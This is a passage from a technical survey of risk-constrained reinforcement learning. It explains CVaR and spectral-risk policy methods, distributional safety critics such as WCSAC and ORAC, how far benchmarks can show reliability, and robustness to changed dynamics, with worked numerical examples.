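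Their simplest example has two actions. The first costs 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and the second always costs 0.5. Let θ be the probability of choosing the first. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 0.5 + 4θ for θ below 0.125 and 1 from there on. The best policy is θ = 0, with a CVaR of 0.5. But a search that starts above 0.125 has a gradient of zero, because the worst tenth of outcomes already consists entirely of costs of 1, and a slightly better policy doesn't change that. A starting point chosen uniformly at random lands on this plateau with probability 7/8. Nested and static CVaR are the same here because there is only one random step, so gradient methods for static CVaR have the same problem.

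Huang and colleagues also bound the gap between a policy and the best one. The bound is the product of two quantities. The first compares how often the best policy and the current policy visit each state. The second is the largest first-order improvement still available, plus residual terms that may be nonzero even at a stationary point. For CVaR, the bound on the residual is proportional to 1/α, so the guarantee weakens as the designer chooses a smaller, more cautious α. They show that the overall bound is tight, since the gap equals it exactly in some problems. If the objective is smooth, the best policy found in T updates approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T, but only up to the same residuals. When the objective is the mean, the residuals are zero and the usual global guarantee holds.

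The nested gradient is also hard to estimate. Tamar and colleagues derived a formula for it, but the formula averages over episodes in which every transition follows the worst reweighted probabilities. A simulator may be able to produce such episodes, but a real environment cannot. An agent could instead run ordinary episodes and weight each by the ratio of its reweighted probability to its ordinary probability. Under CVaR, each step can multiply this weight by up to 1/α, so at α = 0.25 a ten-step episode can receive a weight of more than a million.

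Huang and colleagues replace this product with a learned ratio for each state, which compares how often the agent visits the state under the reweighted and the ordinary transitions. They tested both approaches on a larger cliff task with 4 × 12 squares. The gradient with multiplied ratios diverged, and that method could learn only on a 2 × 4 version. The new method learned a policy on the full grid. When the squares beside the cliff were slippery, the agent with α = 0.25 correctly took a longer and safer path. It also took a longer path when the squares were not slippery, although the shortest path is then best at every α. This unnecessary caution is consistent with the theorem, because a stationary point need not be optimal.

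### Adding a budget with updates at three speeds

Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, gave an early gradient method for problems with a limit on CVaR or on the probability of exceeding a cost. They minimise an expected cost under the limit. Written for an agent that maximises return, the CVaR version uses the threshold t from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and makes three updates:

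t ← t − η₁ λ(1 − P(Z > t)/α)

θ ← θ + η₂ ∇(E[R] − λE[(Z − t)₊]/α)

λ ← max(0, λ + η₃(t + E[(Z − t)₊]/α − d)).

The first update moves t towards VaR, the second improves the policy under the current multiplier, and the third raises the multiplier if the policy exceeds the risk limit. The step sizes all shrink during training, but η₂ shrinks faster than η₁, and η₃ faster still. The proof can therefore analyse one update at a time, treating t as already settled at its best value for the policy update, and the policy as settled too for the multiplier update. Chow and Ghavamzadeh prove convergence to locally optimal policies for this kind of algorithm and for actor-critic versions, which use a learned estimate of future cost instead of complete episodes. Their approach also tracks accumulated cost, which gives the policy the memory that a CVaR limit requires.

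How useful a local guarantee is depends on the shape of the problem. For the mixture of A and B with a budget of 25, the best choice is p = 0.158. Suppose that λ starts at 0 and the policy settles before λ has moved much. The agent then raises p to 1, because B has the higher return. CVaR is now 100, so λ keeps rising. But CVaR is 100 for every p above 0.947, so its gradient is zero there, and no value of λ makes the agent reduce p. The method ends with policy B, whose CVaR is four times the budget. A proof that the resulting policy meets its budget has to exclude such cases by assumption.

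The policy gets trapped because t changes with it. As p rises past 0.947, t drops from 10 to 0, and at t = 0 only the mean cost matters, which is the same for A and B. If t stayed at 10, there would be no plateau, and the rising multiplier would bring the policy back.

### Searching over thresholds

At NeurIPS 2024, Kim and co-authors presented spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation, which maximises mean return under limits on spectral risk measures. The method keeps the thresholds outside the policy update.

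A spectral measure whose weights rise in N steps is a weighted average of N CVaRs. Each CVaR has its own level αᵢ, weight wᵢ and threshold tᵢ, so the measure has the dual form

ρ(Z) = min over t₁, …, t_N of Σᵢ wᵢ(tᵢ + E[(Z − tᵢ)₊]/αᵢ).

Fixing the thresholds turns the risk measure into the mean of a penalty on total cost, as in Bäuerle and Glauner's two-part solution. The inner problem of finding the best policy for these thresholds is then an ordinary constrained Markov decision process on augmented states. Its objective and constraints are all expected values, so its penalty does not have the plateaus that trap a CVaR gradient.

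The outer problem is to find the best thresholds. The method learns a probability distribution over sets of thresholds and shifts probability towards those whose inner problem gives the highest return within the budget. For A and B, the distribution should concentrate near t = 10, the best threshold found earlier. Because the search compares many thresholds, it can avoid getting stuck at a poor starting value, which can happen when alternating between a policy and its own VaR.

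A spectrum that rises smoothly has to be approximated by steps. If the step weights differ from the true ones by at most δ at every quantile, and costs are never negative, the error in the measured risk is at most δ times the mean cost. MINVAR with n = 10 has weights that rise from 0 to 10. A hundred steps of equal height, each set to the average weight over its interval, stay within 0.1 of the true weights. Policy B has a mean cost of 10, so the error in its risk of about 80 is at most 1. But each step adds another threshold to the search.

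Kim and co-authors prove convergence to a global optimum when states and actions are finite, which is a much stronger result than convergence to a stationary point. This is possible because the inner problem contains only means and the outer search compares thresholds directly. The proof requires that the inner training reach the best policy for the thresholds it is given, that some thresholds allow a policy to meet the limit, and that the outer distribution not rule out the best thresholds too early. The global optimum is that of the problem with step weights, so the approximation error remains.

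Moghimi and Ku warn that learning the thresholds by gradient can require a lot of computation. Their own alternating method, described earlier, requires less but can get stuck.

### Limiting the expected excess over a budget

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid the search over thresholds by constraining something simpler. They require

E[(Z − b)₊] ≤ 0,

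where b is a cost budget. Taken literally, this means that cost almost never exceeds b. In practice they allow a small tolerance ε, partly because no policy can make the left side negative and satisfy the limit with a margin.

The expected excess is not a coherent risk measure. Adding 5 to every cost leaves it unchanged if all costs stay below b, which breaks translation invariance. But it does control CVaR. Setting t = b in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives, for every α,

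CVaR_α(Z) ≤ b + E[(Z − b)₊]/α.

A policy within the tolerance therefore has a CVaR of at most b + ε/α. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1, for example, this bound is 5 above the budget.

The UCP algorithm modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions. The policy takes as input the budget that remains after the costs so far. A quantile model predicts the distribution of future return and cost, from which UCP computes the return minus λ times the expected excess. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and a separate network learns a suitable λ for each budget. The finished policy works with different budgets without retraining.

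Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation. An earlier theorem by Ávila Pires and co-authors implies that dynamic programming can solve the inner problem for a fixed λ. The theorem does not cover the search for λ, and it applies to discounted accumulated cost, while UCP tracks the undiscounted total. The discounted version, which is closest to the theory, performed much worse.

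The experiments used Safety-Gymnasium. In all sixteen navigation tasks, UCP had the highest return among the methods that kept mean cost within a limit of 25, and it matched or beat the others in six speed tasks. For each speed task, the researchers chose UCP's budget from four values after training, which gave UCP some advantage.

Tests on the CarGoal task separate the effect of the constraint from that of the rest of the design. Every variant below had a budget of 25.

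| Variant | Limit on | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | expected excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP trained for one budget | expected excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| UCP with a mean limit | mean | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Mean limit, no memory of cost | mean | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

UCP's expected excess over 25 was about 0.094 × 6.4 = 0.6, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 was at most 25 + 0.6/0.1 = 31. With a limit on the mean instead, well over a tenth of episodes exceeded 25, and those episodes averaged 46, so the CVaR was at least 46. UCP's return was only 2% lower. The two variants differ only in the form of the constraint, so this is strong evidence that the form changes the tail.

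The table also shows that the constraint does not explain UCP's lead on the benchmark. The variant with a mean limit and no memory had a higher return than UCP and still met the benchmark's own limit on the mean. The best earlier method that met the limit had a return of about 29, so much of the gain must come from the quantile model and other design features shared by all the variants.

In a version with several constraints, each kind of harm has its own budget, quantile model and multiplier. On a harder task with hazards and fragile vases, relaxing only the hazard budget from 0 to 25 raised the mean hazard cost from 2.7 to 5.9 and left the vase costs nearly unchanged. With all three budgets at 15, the agent earned 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5, while UCP with a single combined budget earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

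### The guarantees compared

| Method | Risk measure | Place | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamar and colleagues, static gradient | coherent, with a known envelope | objective | estimated gradient converges to the true one | finitely many outcomes, smooth envelope limits, growing batches |
| Huang and colleagues | nested coherent | objective | near the optimum, up to a residual | table of action probabilities, exact gradients, smooth objective |
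| *On the Approximation and Convergence* | CVaR | objective | approximately stationary point in finitely many updates | known transitions, bounded derivatives, VaR fixed at one grid value |
| Luo and Delage | CVaR | objective | that of the plain CVaR gradient | ω fades to zero |
| Chow and Ghavamzadeh | CVaR or chance limit | constraint | locally optimal policy | updates at separate speeds |
| Kim and co-authors | spectral | constraint | global optimum | finite states and actions, weights in steps |
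| Moghimi and Ávila Pires | expected excess (not coherent) | constraint | none for the constrained problem | none stated |

The strongest guarantees apply to tabular policies, where the agent can change its behaviour in one state without affecting any other. A neural network shares its weights across states, so an update that makes a robot more careful near people may also make it slower in an empty corridor. Such conflicts can produce stationary points that a tabular policy would not have.

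Most of the proofs also assume that the agent can evaluate its policy accurately. Huang and colleagues allow for errors in a learned estimate of future cost, but their bound on the average size of the gradient then includes a term that more training does not remove unless the errors shrink. For CVaR, errors matter most in the tail, where a small mistake in the overall distribution can become 1/α times as large.

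None of the guarantees applies to a particular policy trained for a finite number of episodes. An algorithm that converges in the limit can still produce a policy that is over budget when training stops, so a designer still has to test that policy on fresh episodes.

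## Learned cost distributions tested in simulators

A gradient method needs an estimate of the current policy's risk at every update. One way to get this estimate is to train a distributional safety critic, a neural network that predicts the distribution of future cost from a state and an action. The policy is a second network, called the actor. Since 2021, researchers have developed several algorithms that use both networks and tested them on simulated robots, mostly in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium.

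### From ten quantiles to a constraint

Suppose the critic has ten quantiles, and for one action in one state it predicts these costs:

0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 13, 18, 30, 60.

Each number stands for a tenth of the possible outcomes, so the mean is 14.2. The CVaR at α = 0.2 is the average of the worst two, which is 45. At α = 0.25 it also includes half of the third worst, which gives (60 + 30 + 0.5 × 18)/2.5 = 39.6. With a budget of 25, the action is acceptable if the constraint is on the mean, but not if it is on the CVaR at either level.

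Most of the algorithms respond by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, λ. With a step size of 0.001, an estimated CVaR of 45 raises λ by 0.001 × (45 − 25) = 0.02. The actor is then updated to favour actions with a high expected return minus λ times CVaR. Suppose the action above has an expected return of 10, and a slower action has a return of 9 and always has a cost of 15. The slower action has a lower return and a higher mean cost, so it would never score better if the critic predicted only means. With CVaR at α = 0.2, it scores better once λ exceeds 1/30.

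Other algorithms restrict the policy update instead, either with the logarithmic barrier described earlier or with a trust region. A trust region limits how far one update can change the action probabilities, so that the risk estimated for the old policy is still roughly right for the new one.

The critic learns through the distributional Bellman equation, so errors in the tail spread from later states to earlier ones. At α = 0.1, the ten-quantile estimate also uses only the top quantile, the 95th percentile, which is the same whether the worst 4% of episodes have a cost of 60 or 600.

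### A barrier that keeps the policy inside the budget

Zhang and Weng's barrier method is called Safe Distributional Policy Optimization (SDPO). Its barrier term for each constraint is log(d − ρ(Z))/η, and a larger η lets the policy come closer to the budget d. SDPO connects the actor's output to the critic's input, so standard software can compute how changing the policy's weights would change the estimated risk. This works for any risk measure that has a gradient.

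A barrier can find a solution that a multiplier misses. In the earlier mixture of policies A and B, the CVaR is 10 + 95p, the return is 8 + 2p and the CVaR budget is 25. The best choice, p = 0.158, does not maximise the Lagrangian for any λ. The barrier objective, 8 + 2p + log(15 − 95p)/η, has its maximum just below that point, at p = 0.133 when η = 20. The CVaR there is 22.6, and the return is 0.05 below that of the best choice. Zhang and Weng prove that the loss from a barrier is at most the sum of 1/η over the constraints, which is also 0.05 here. Their proof needs a condition on the Lagrangian that this mixture does not satisfy, but the bound still holds in this case. The calculation assumes that training starts from a safe policy and that the critic's CVaR is correct.

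In random decision problems with 1,000 states, SDPO satisfied a CVaR limit at α = 0.1 and learned faster than a multiplier method by Chow and Ghavamzadeh. In Safety Gym, Zhang and Weng compared it with IPO, a barrier method that learns only means. SDPO had higher returns, learned faster, or both, on every task. But the main Safety Gym comparison limited only the mean cost, so it shows that a learned distribution helps training but provides little evidence about the tail. A third experiment used CVaR with stock prices from 2019. The constrained agents eventually earned more than an unconstrained one, but one year of prices is too little to tell whether this was due to caution or luck.

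### A critic that assumes a normal distribution

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which became a common baseline. It adds a safety critic to soft actor-critic (SAC) and treats future cost as normally distributed. The critic then has to learn only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and CVaR has a simple formula:

CVaR_α = μ + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α,

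where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The factor multiplying σ is about 0.2 at α = 0.9, 0.8 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1.

The variance can be learned step by step, like the mean. If Z′ is the cost from the next state on, the expected square of c + γZ′ is

c² + 2γc E[Z′] + γ² E[Z′²],

and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance.

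Assuming that costs are normally distributed can make the CVaR estimate too high or too low. Policy B has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 43.6. At α = 0.5, the normal formula gives 44.8, more than twice the true CVaR of 20. At α = 0.05, it gives about 100, half the true value of 200. The underestimate is the more dangerous error, and it occurs at the small values of α that a cautious designer would choose.

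In the main test, a simulated robot drove to a goal past hazards in fixed positions. Each step inside a hazard had a cost of 1, and the budget was 15. The table gives results from 300 test episodes. SAC does not limit cost, while CPO and SAC-Lag limit the mean cost.

| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
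| SAC-Lag | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lag behaved much like policy B. Its worst tenth of episodes contributed 0.1 × 141.8 = 14.2 to a mean cost of 14.3, so the other nine-tenths had almost no cost. It met its limit on mean cost, but its worst episodes had far higher costs than those of the agent with no limit. Every version of WCSAC met its own CVaR limit, but only the version trained at α = 0.1 kept the worst tenth of episodes within 15.

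These results come from only three training runs per method, so the worst 30 episodes could all belong to one badly trained policy. The row for α = 0.9 also suggests that something besides the constraint affected the results. A limit at α = 0.9 is barely stricter than a limit on the mean, but the agent trained with it had less than a third of SAC-Lag's mean cost and twice its return. Its policy would also have satisfied SAC-Lag's constraint, so SAC-Lag had failed to find a good policy.

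### Why averaging over states understates risk

The same group's later paper, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, added a version of WCSAC with a quantile critic, which takes a quantile level as an extra input and returns the cost at that level. To estimate CVaR at α = 0.1, the algorithm draws random levels between 0.9 and 1 and averages the resulting costs. The paper concluded that the normal approximation is easy to implement but may underestimate cost, while the quantile critic leads to more conservative behaviour and good control of risk.

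Even a perfect quantile critic can give the wrong answer for the whole task, because it predicts a separate distribution from each state. WCSAC averages the resulting CVaRs over states from its stored experience to update λ, and SDPO, as noted earlier, averages them over starting states. Suppose that policy B's first state already reveals whether the road is clear or blocked. The critic correctly predicts a CVaR of 0 for a clear road and 200 for a blocked one. The average is

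0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 200 = 10,

which is just the mean cost. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. With a budget of 25, the algorithm would accept B and might even lower λ.

The average over starting states never exceeds the true CVaR, because CVaR is concave under mixing. The two are equal only if the worst fraction α of all episodes includes, or can be chosen to include, the same fraction of each starting state's episodes. The more an agent can predict about an episode's cost from the first observation, the further the average tends to fall below the true CVaR.

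Averaging over states from the whole episode adds a second error, because the critic predicts only future cost. If there is no discounting and every episode has a total cost of 50, spread evenly over its length, the predicted remaining cost falls from 50 to 0 and averages 25. An algorithm that compared this average with a budget of 25 would detect no violation, although every episode costs twice the budget.

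The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula removes the first error if the algorithm uses the same threshold t for every starting state. At t = 0 and α = 0.1, the value of t + E[(Z − t)₊]/α is 0 for the clear road and 200/0.1 = 2,000 for the blocked one. The average is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100, which is the correct CVaR. At later states, the excess over t also depends on the cost so far, so an exact calculation needs the augmented state.

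### Cautious exploration and several constraints

In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022) learned the distribution of cost but limited only its mean. Their algorithm, CDMPO, is designed to reduce harm during training. The actor proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted mean cost. An extra term in the critic's loss lowers the predicted cost for actions in stored experience and raises it for actions the current policy proposes, so unfamiliar actions get higher cost estimates.

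CDMPO also changes how λ is updated, using a method adapted from the controllers that hold a machine at a set temperature or speed. It sets λ from the current excess over the budget, the latest rise in cost and a record of past excesses. An ordinary controller adds up the past excesses. If cost is 10 over budget for the first hundred updates, the sum reaches 1,000 and can keep λ high long after the policy has become safe. CDMPO instead uses a weighted average, which stays at 10 or below in this example and gives violations less weight as they age.

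On CarGoal, where a simulated car drives to a series of goals under a budget of 25, training produced 109 violations with one candidate action, 74 with five and 60 with ten. Adding the extra loss term reduced the number to 20. In tests after training, most of CDMPO's episodes stayed within the budget, while three standard multiplier methods exceeded it in about half of theirs. WCSAC also had few violations but a much lower return. In a separate comparison, the same algorithm had a higher return and fewer violations with learned distributions than with learned means.

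These results show how often cost exceeded the budget, but Zhang and colleagues did not report CVaR. The selection rule also does not account for the tail of the cost distribution. Given one action that always costs 11 and another with policy B's cost distribution, the rule selects the second because its mean cost is lower, at 10.

A legged robot must keep its balance, hold its body high enough and place its feet at the right times, and correcting one problem can worsen another. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) proposed an algorithm called SDAC for such tasks. When a policy violates several constraints, SDAC solves a small optimisation problem to find one update that addresses them all. Some earlier methods correct one violated constraint per update, so the robot may alternate between tilting and crouching.

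SDAC estimates CVaR from the mean and standard deviation of cost, as the first version of WCSAC does. Its critic learns from targets that combine its own predictions with costs observed over stretches of different lengths. Using more observed cost reduces the bias caused by the critic's early errors. Kim, Lee and Oh report that SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the baselines to satisfy every constraint in tasks with several constraints, and had 1.78 times fewer violations in tasks with one. They note that the method requires a lot of computation when there are many constraints.

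### The comparison at NeurIPS 2024

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim et al., 2024), which introduced the spectral-risk-constrained policy optimisation (SRCPO) described in the previous section, made the broadest comparison of these algorithms, testing six under CVaR constraints. CVaR-CPO and CPPO learn the threshold t along with the policy. SDPO and the quantile version of WCSAC average the CVaRs of individual states. SDAC uses the normal approximation, and SRCPO searches over thresholds.

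In four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a point-shaped robot or a car had to reach a goal or press the correct button, with a cost of 1 for entering a hazard or hitting an obstacle. In the other tasks, a two-legged and a four-legged robot had to match a target velocity without falling, with separate costs for tilting too far, letting the body drop too low and having feet off the ground when they should touch it. Each cost had its own threshold, defined as an average per step and converted to a discounted total. With γ = 0.99, for example, an average of 0.01 per step corresponds to a total of 1.

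On every task, SRCPO earned the highest reward among the algorithms whose cost stayed below the thresholds. The quantile version of WCSAC earned the highest reward overall in Safety-Gymnasium but exceeded the cost threshold. Kim and co-authors attribute this to WCSAC averaging per-state risks, which gives a lower value than the risk of the whole task. This explanation is plausible because Safety-Gymnasium places hazards at random before each episode and lets the robot sense them, so the first observation can already reveal much about the later cost.

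The comparison plots the mean cost per step during training, although the constraints were on CVaR. CVaR is never below the mean, so apart from the effects of discounting, a mean above the threshold shows that an algorithm broke its constraint. The algorithms with means below the threshold may also have broken theirs, since an agent with policy B's distribution would have a low curve.

Kim and co-authors suggest that SRCPO probably did best because it alone has an optimality guarantee, which covers finite problems and policies that depend on the augmented state. To compare the algorithms fairly, they changed both SRCPO and CVaR-CPO to use only the ordinary state, so the networks they tested lacked the memory of past cost that the theory requires. SRCPO's results are good evidence for its search over thresholds and its policy updates, but they don't test the theorem or show how much memory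 would have helped.

Another experiment on the goal task with the point robot compared three risk measures, each at three levels of caution. More caution reduced both cost and reward under all three. CVaR left the widest spread between high and low costs because it weights all outcomes in the tail equally. The other two, including the normal-based weighting that Markowitz and colleagues used for rewards, give more weight to worse outcomes. This experiment is more informative about safety than the main comparison because it examines the cost distribution as well as its mean.

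### Optimistic exploration

McCarthy and colleagues found the same weakness in WCSAC in July 2025. They trained it on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 10 on CVaR at α = 0.5, comparing the original quantile estimate with the fixed-threshold form from SRCPO. Across five training runs, the original version had a CVaR of 14.3 on PointGoal and 25.8 on PointButton. The fixed-threshold version reduced these to 9.0 and 13.0 with only a slight fall in return, though it still exceeded the limit on PointButton. The two versions are otherwise the same, so the experiment is strong evidence that the way an algorithm combines the critic's outputs matters. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the weakness to the difficulty of optimising a nonlinear measure, which is compatible with the averaging error.

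They mainly studied exploration. In the maze described earlier, WCSAC often failed to find the safe path because it overestimated its cost. Their algorithm, ORAC, trains several critics from different random starting weights and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. To estimate each cost quantile optimistically, it subtracts a multiple of the critics' standard deviation from their average. If two critics predict 40 and 60, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so a multiple of 1 gives an estimate of 40. For return, ORAC adds the multiple instead.

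ORAC uses these estimates only to gather experience. At each step, it shifts the intended action a limited distance towards higher optimistic return and lower optimistic CVaR. It also lowers the weight on cost when the optimistic CVaR is under the budget and raises the weight when the CVaR is over. ORAC still trains its final policy on ordinary estimates, as WCSAC does.

This helped in the maze, where a guard appears on the short path with a small probability. The agent cannot observe beforehand whether the guard is there. The short path costs 20 with the guard and 2 without, while the long path always costs 4. With a guard probability of 0.15, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, just under the limit of 5, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. In ten training runs, ORAC found the long path every time and WCSAC found it in 60% of runs. With a guard probability of 0.1, the rates were 80% for ORAC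 and 30% for WCSAC. An agent that limited only the mean always took the short path.

The gain was smaller on larger tasks. The table gives the return, the CVaR at α = 0.5 and the CVaR at α = 0.25, in that order, averaged over ten training runs with 100 test episodes each. The cost limit was 10, and WCSAC used the fixed-threshold form.

| Agent | PointGoal | PointButton |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag, limit on mean | 35.1, 25.4, 31.0 | 14.6, 29.4, 36.1 |
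| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8, 8.7, 11.9 | 14.2, 11.9, 16.5 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2, 8.9, 12.4 | 13.9, 9.6, 13.2 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1, 7.2, 10.6 | 10.1, 8.3, 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8, 7.2, 10.0 | 11.2, 8.7, 12.7 |

On PointGoal, ORAC at α = 0.5 had a CVaR 65% lower than SAC-Lag's and a return only 3% lower. But SAC-Lag's mean cost was 15.5, well above its limit of 10, so enforcing that limit correctly might have closed part of the gap in CVaR. The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are mostly smaller than the variation between training runs. ORAC's results also depended on its settings. In PointButton at α = 0.5, McCarthy and colleagues tried two other degrees of optimism about cost and two others about return, mostly with four runs each, and all four settings gave a CVaR above 10.

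The last test was a month of heating and cooling a simulated building. Cost measured departures from the desired temperature, with a limit of 720 for 720 time steps and α = 0.05. During power cuts, about 10% of the time, the agent had to rely on solar power and a battery. ORAC and WCSAC met the limit with CVaRs of 703 and 700, while SAC-Lag exceeded it with 861. However, ORAC and WCSAC used much more grid electricity or used it at worse times, and they scored less than half as well as SAC-Lag on the energy objective. ORAC also let the temperature leave the comfort range during 65% of the time without power. An agent can therefore keep the monthly total within the limit and still perform badly during the hours the designer worries about.

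### Fitting a curve to the tail

Another response to scarce tail data is to assume that the tail has a regular shape. In extreme value theory, the amounts by which random costs exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, for a wide class of cost distributions:

P(Z − u > x | Z > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. After fitting both numbers, an algorithm can calculate CVaR at levels for which it has very few observations.

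Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes cost more than 50, and the fit gives σ = 20 and ξ = 0.25. The cost that 1% of episodes exceed is then 50 + 80 × (10^0.25 − 1), or about 112, and the CVaR at α = 0.01 is (112 + 20 − 0.25 × 50)/(1 − 0.25), or about 160. This estimate uses all 100 episodes above the threshold, whereas the ordinary estimate would average only the worst ten.

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) used this approach to minimise CVaR in several simulations, including one where an agent hedges financial options. The approach could outperform methods based on the raw sample, which did quite poorly when tail observations were scarce. It estimates gradients by changing the policy's parameters slightly and measuring the effect, so it suits policies with few parameters rather than large neural networks.

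*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to constrained problems. It starts from a boundary based on the expected cost, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the costs beyond it, and uses the fit to set a stricter boundary further out. During learning, the algorithm prioritises stored samples beyond the new boundary. It constrains a quantile, so the objections to value at risk apply. Extreme value theory also applies to thresholds far out in the tail, and an expected cost is not usually that far out, so the fit has to be checked against data in each task.

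A curve fitted to recorded costs gives no information about kinds of accident missing from the data. If every recorded cost comes from driving too close to obstacles, the curve extrapolates from near misses. A collision may cost a hundred times as much, with no gradual transition between the two. Policy B is an extreme case because its costs jump from 0 to 200 and the excesses have no smooth shape to fit.

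### How much a benchmark result can show

The number of training runs limits how well these experiments can measure reliability. If an algorithm produces an unsafe policy in one training run out of five, a test with three runs, like the first WCSAC test, would show no failures about half the time. With ten runs, that chance falls to 11%. Averages over runs can also hide a failure, since nine policies well inside the budget can offset one that is far over it.

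Estimating the tail of a single policy takes many test episodes. For policy B at α = 0.1, each episode with a cost of 200 in a 100-episode test adds 20 to the estimated CVaR. The number of these episodes averages five but varies between tests, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 44, while the true value is 100. Reducing the standard deviation to 10 takes about 1,900 episodes. Pooling 100 episodes from each of ten policies gives a less variable estimate, but it measures the training method more than any one policy a designer might deploy.

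The number of violations depends heavily on how a violation is defined. Yang, Simão and colleagues describe a two-step task in which moving has a cost of 1 and the limit is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, within the limit, but exceeds the limit in 81% of episodes. Each of those episodes has a cost of 2, which is 0.05 over the limit. Another agent might exceed the limit in only 1% of episodes, with a cost of 500 each time. It would have fewer violations than the first agent but a higher CVaR.

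When a trained policy exceeds its CVaR budget, the cause may be a wrong prediction by the critic or a failure to act on a correct one. Comparing the predicted CVaR with the measured one would distinguish the two. A problem with a known answer allows a more direct check. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, estimated the CVaR of a heavy-tailed distribution between 0 and 1 from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples. Accuracy improved with more samples, but they warn that adding samples may not improve it substantially. One likely reason is that their smoothing method spreads each sample over a fixed width of 0.3, which causes a distortion that more samples don't remove.

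The largest difference between these benchmarks and the original safety problem is that disasters are more common in the benchmarks. The guard in the maze appears in at least one episode in ten, and nearly every month in the building simulation includes power cuts. ORAC's CVaR in the building was only 12% above its mean, while policy B's was ten times its mean. In Safety-Gymnasium, most harm builds up one unit at a time, and no single event is far worse than the rest.

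Harm that occurs in one episode in a thousand would be much harder to learn about. The Safety-Gymnasium agents of McCarthy and colleagues trained for 5 million steps in episodes of up to 400 steps, or about 12,500 full episodes. Such an accident would occur about twelve times during training, under policies that kept changing. The agents stored only the last million steps, which would contain two or three accidents on average and sometimes none. A critic with 32 evenly spaced quantiles also has none above the 98.4th percentile, so even a perfectly trained one could assign that accident no cost.

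## Tests under changed dynamics and on robots

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly test a policy in the simulation it was trained in. A real robot may carry a heavier load, slip on a wetter floor or receive its sensor readings late. These differences change the probability of each next state, and therefore how often the policy incurs high costs. If policy B meets its blocked road in 10% of episodes instead of 5%, its CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from 100 to 200, even though the policy has not changed.

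### What a risk limit guarantees when the model is wrong

A coherent risk measure is the highest expected cost over the distributions in its risk envelope, so a limit on the measure also limits the mean cost under each of those distributions. For CVaR at level α, the envelope contains the distributions that make no episode more than 1/α times as likely as in training. A policy with a CVaR of 25 at α = 0.1 therefore has a mean cost of at most 25 in any environment that makes no episode more than ten times as likely as in training.

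Limiting the tail under changed dynamics requires a stricter limit in training. Suppose no episode becomes more than k times as likely. Reweighting episodes in the new environment by up to 1/α then amounts to reweighting those in the training environment by up to k/α, so CVaR at level α in the new environment is at most CVaR at level α/k in training. Policy B reaches this bound when the blocked road becomes twice as likely. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 200, the same as its training CVaR at α = 0.05.

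The cap applies to whole episodes, and small changes multiply over many steps. If every step of a 100-step episode becomes 2.3% more likely, the episode becomes about ten times as likely, which reaches the cap at α = 0.1. Nested CVaR applies the cap separately at each step, so it covers much larger changes.

Neither version covers an outcome that had zero probability in training, and even ordinary changes in dynamics can produce such outcomes. In a deterministic simulator, each action in a given state leads to one next state. Lower friction leads to a different next state, which no reweighting of the training outcomes can produce. A sensor delay can also take the robot outside the envelope, because it can make the policy choose actions it would never have chosen in that state during training.

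Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, widens the range of dynamics in the risk envelope. Suppose each training episode uses one of ten equally likely levels of friction. CVaR at α = 0.1 allows an outcome's probability to be multiplied by up to ten, which is enough to put all the weight on one level. The CVaR over all episodes is therefore at least as high as the mean cost at each level. A limit on it bounds the mean cost at all ten levels, but not at a more slippery level absent from training.

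### A risk measure over transition models

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address model error directly. They start with a probability distribution μ over transition models and apply a coherent distortion risk measure ρ to it at every step. The expected cost from a state and action becomes

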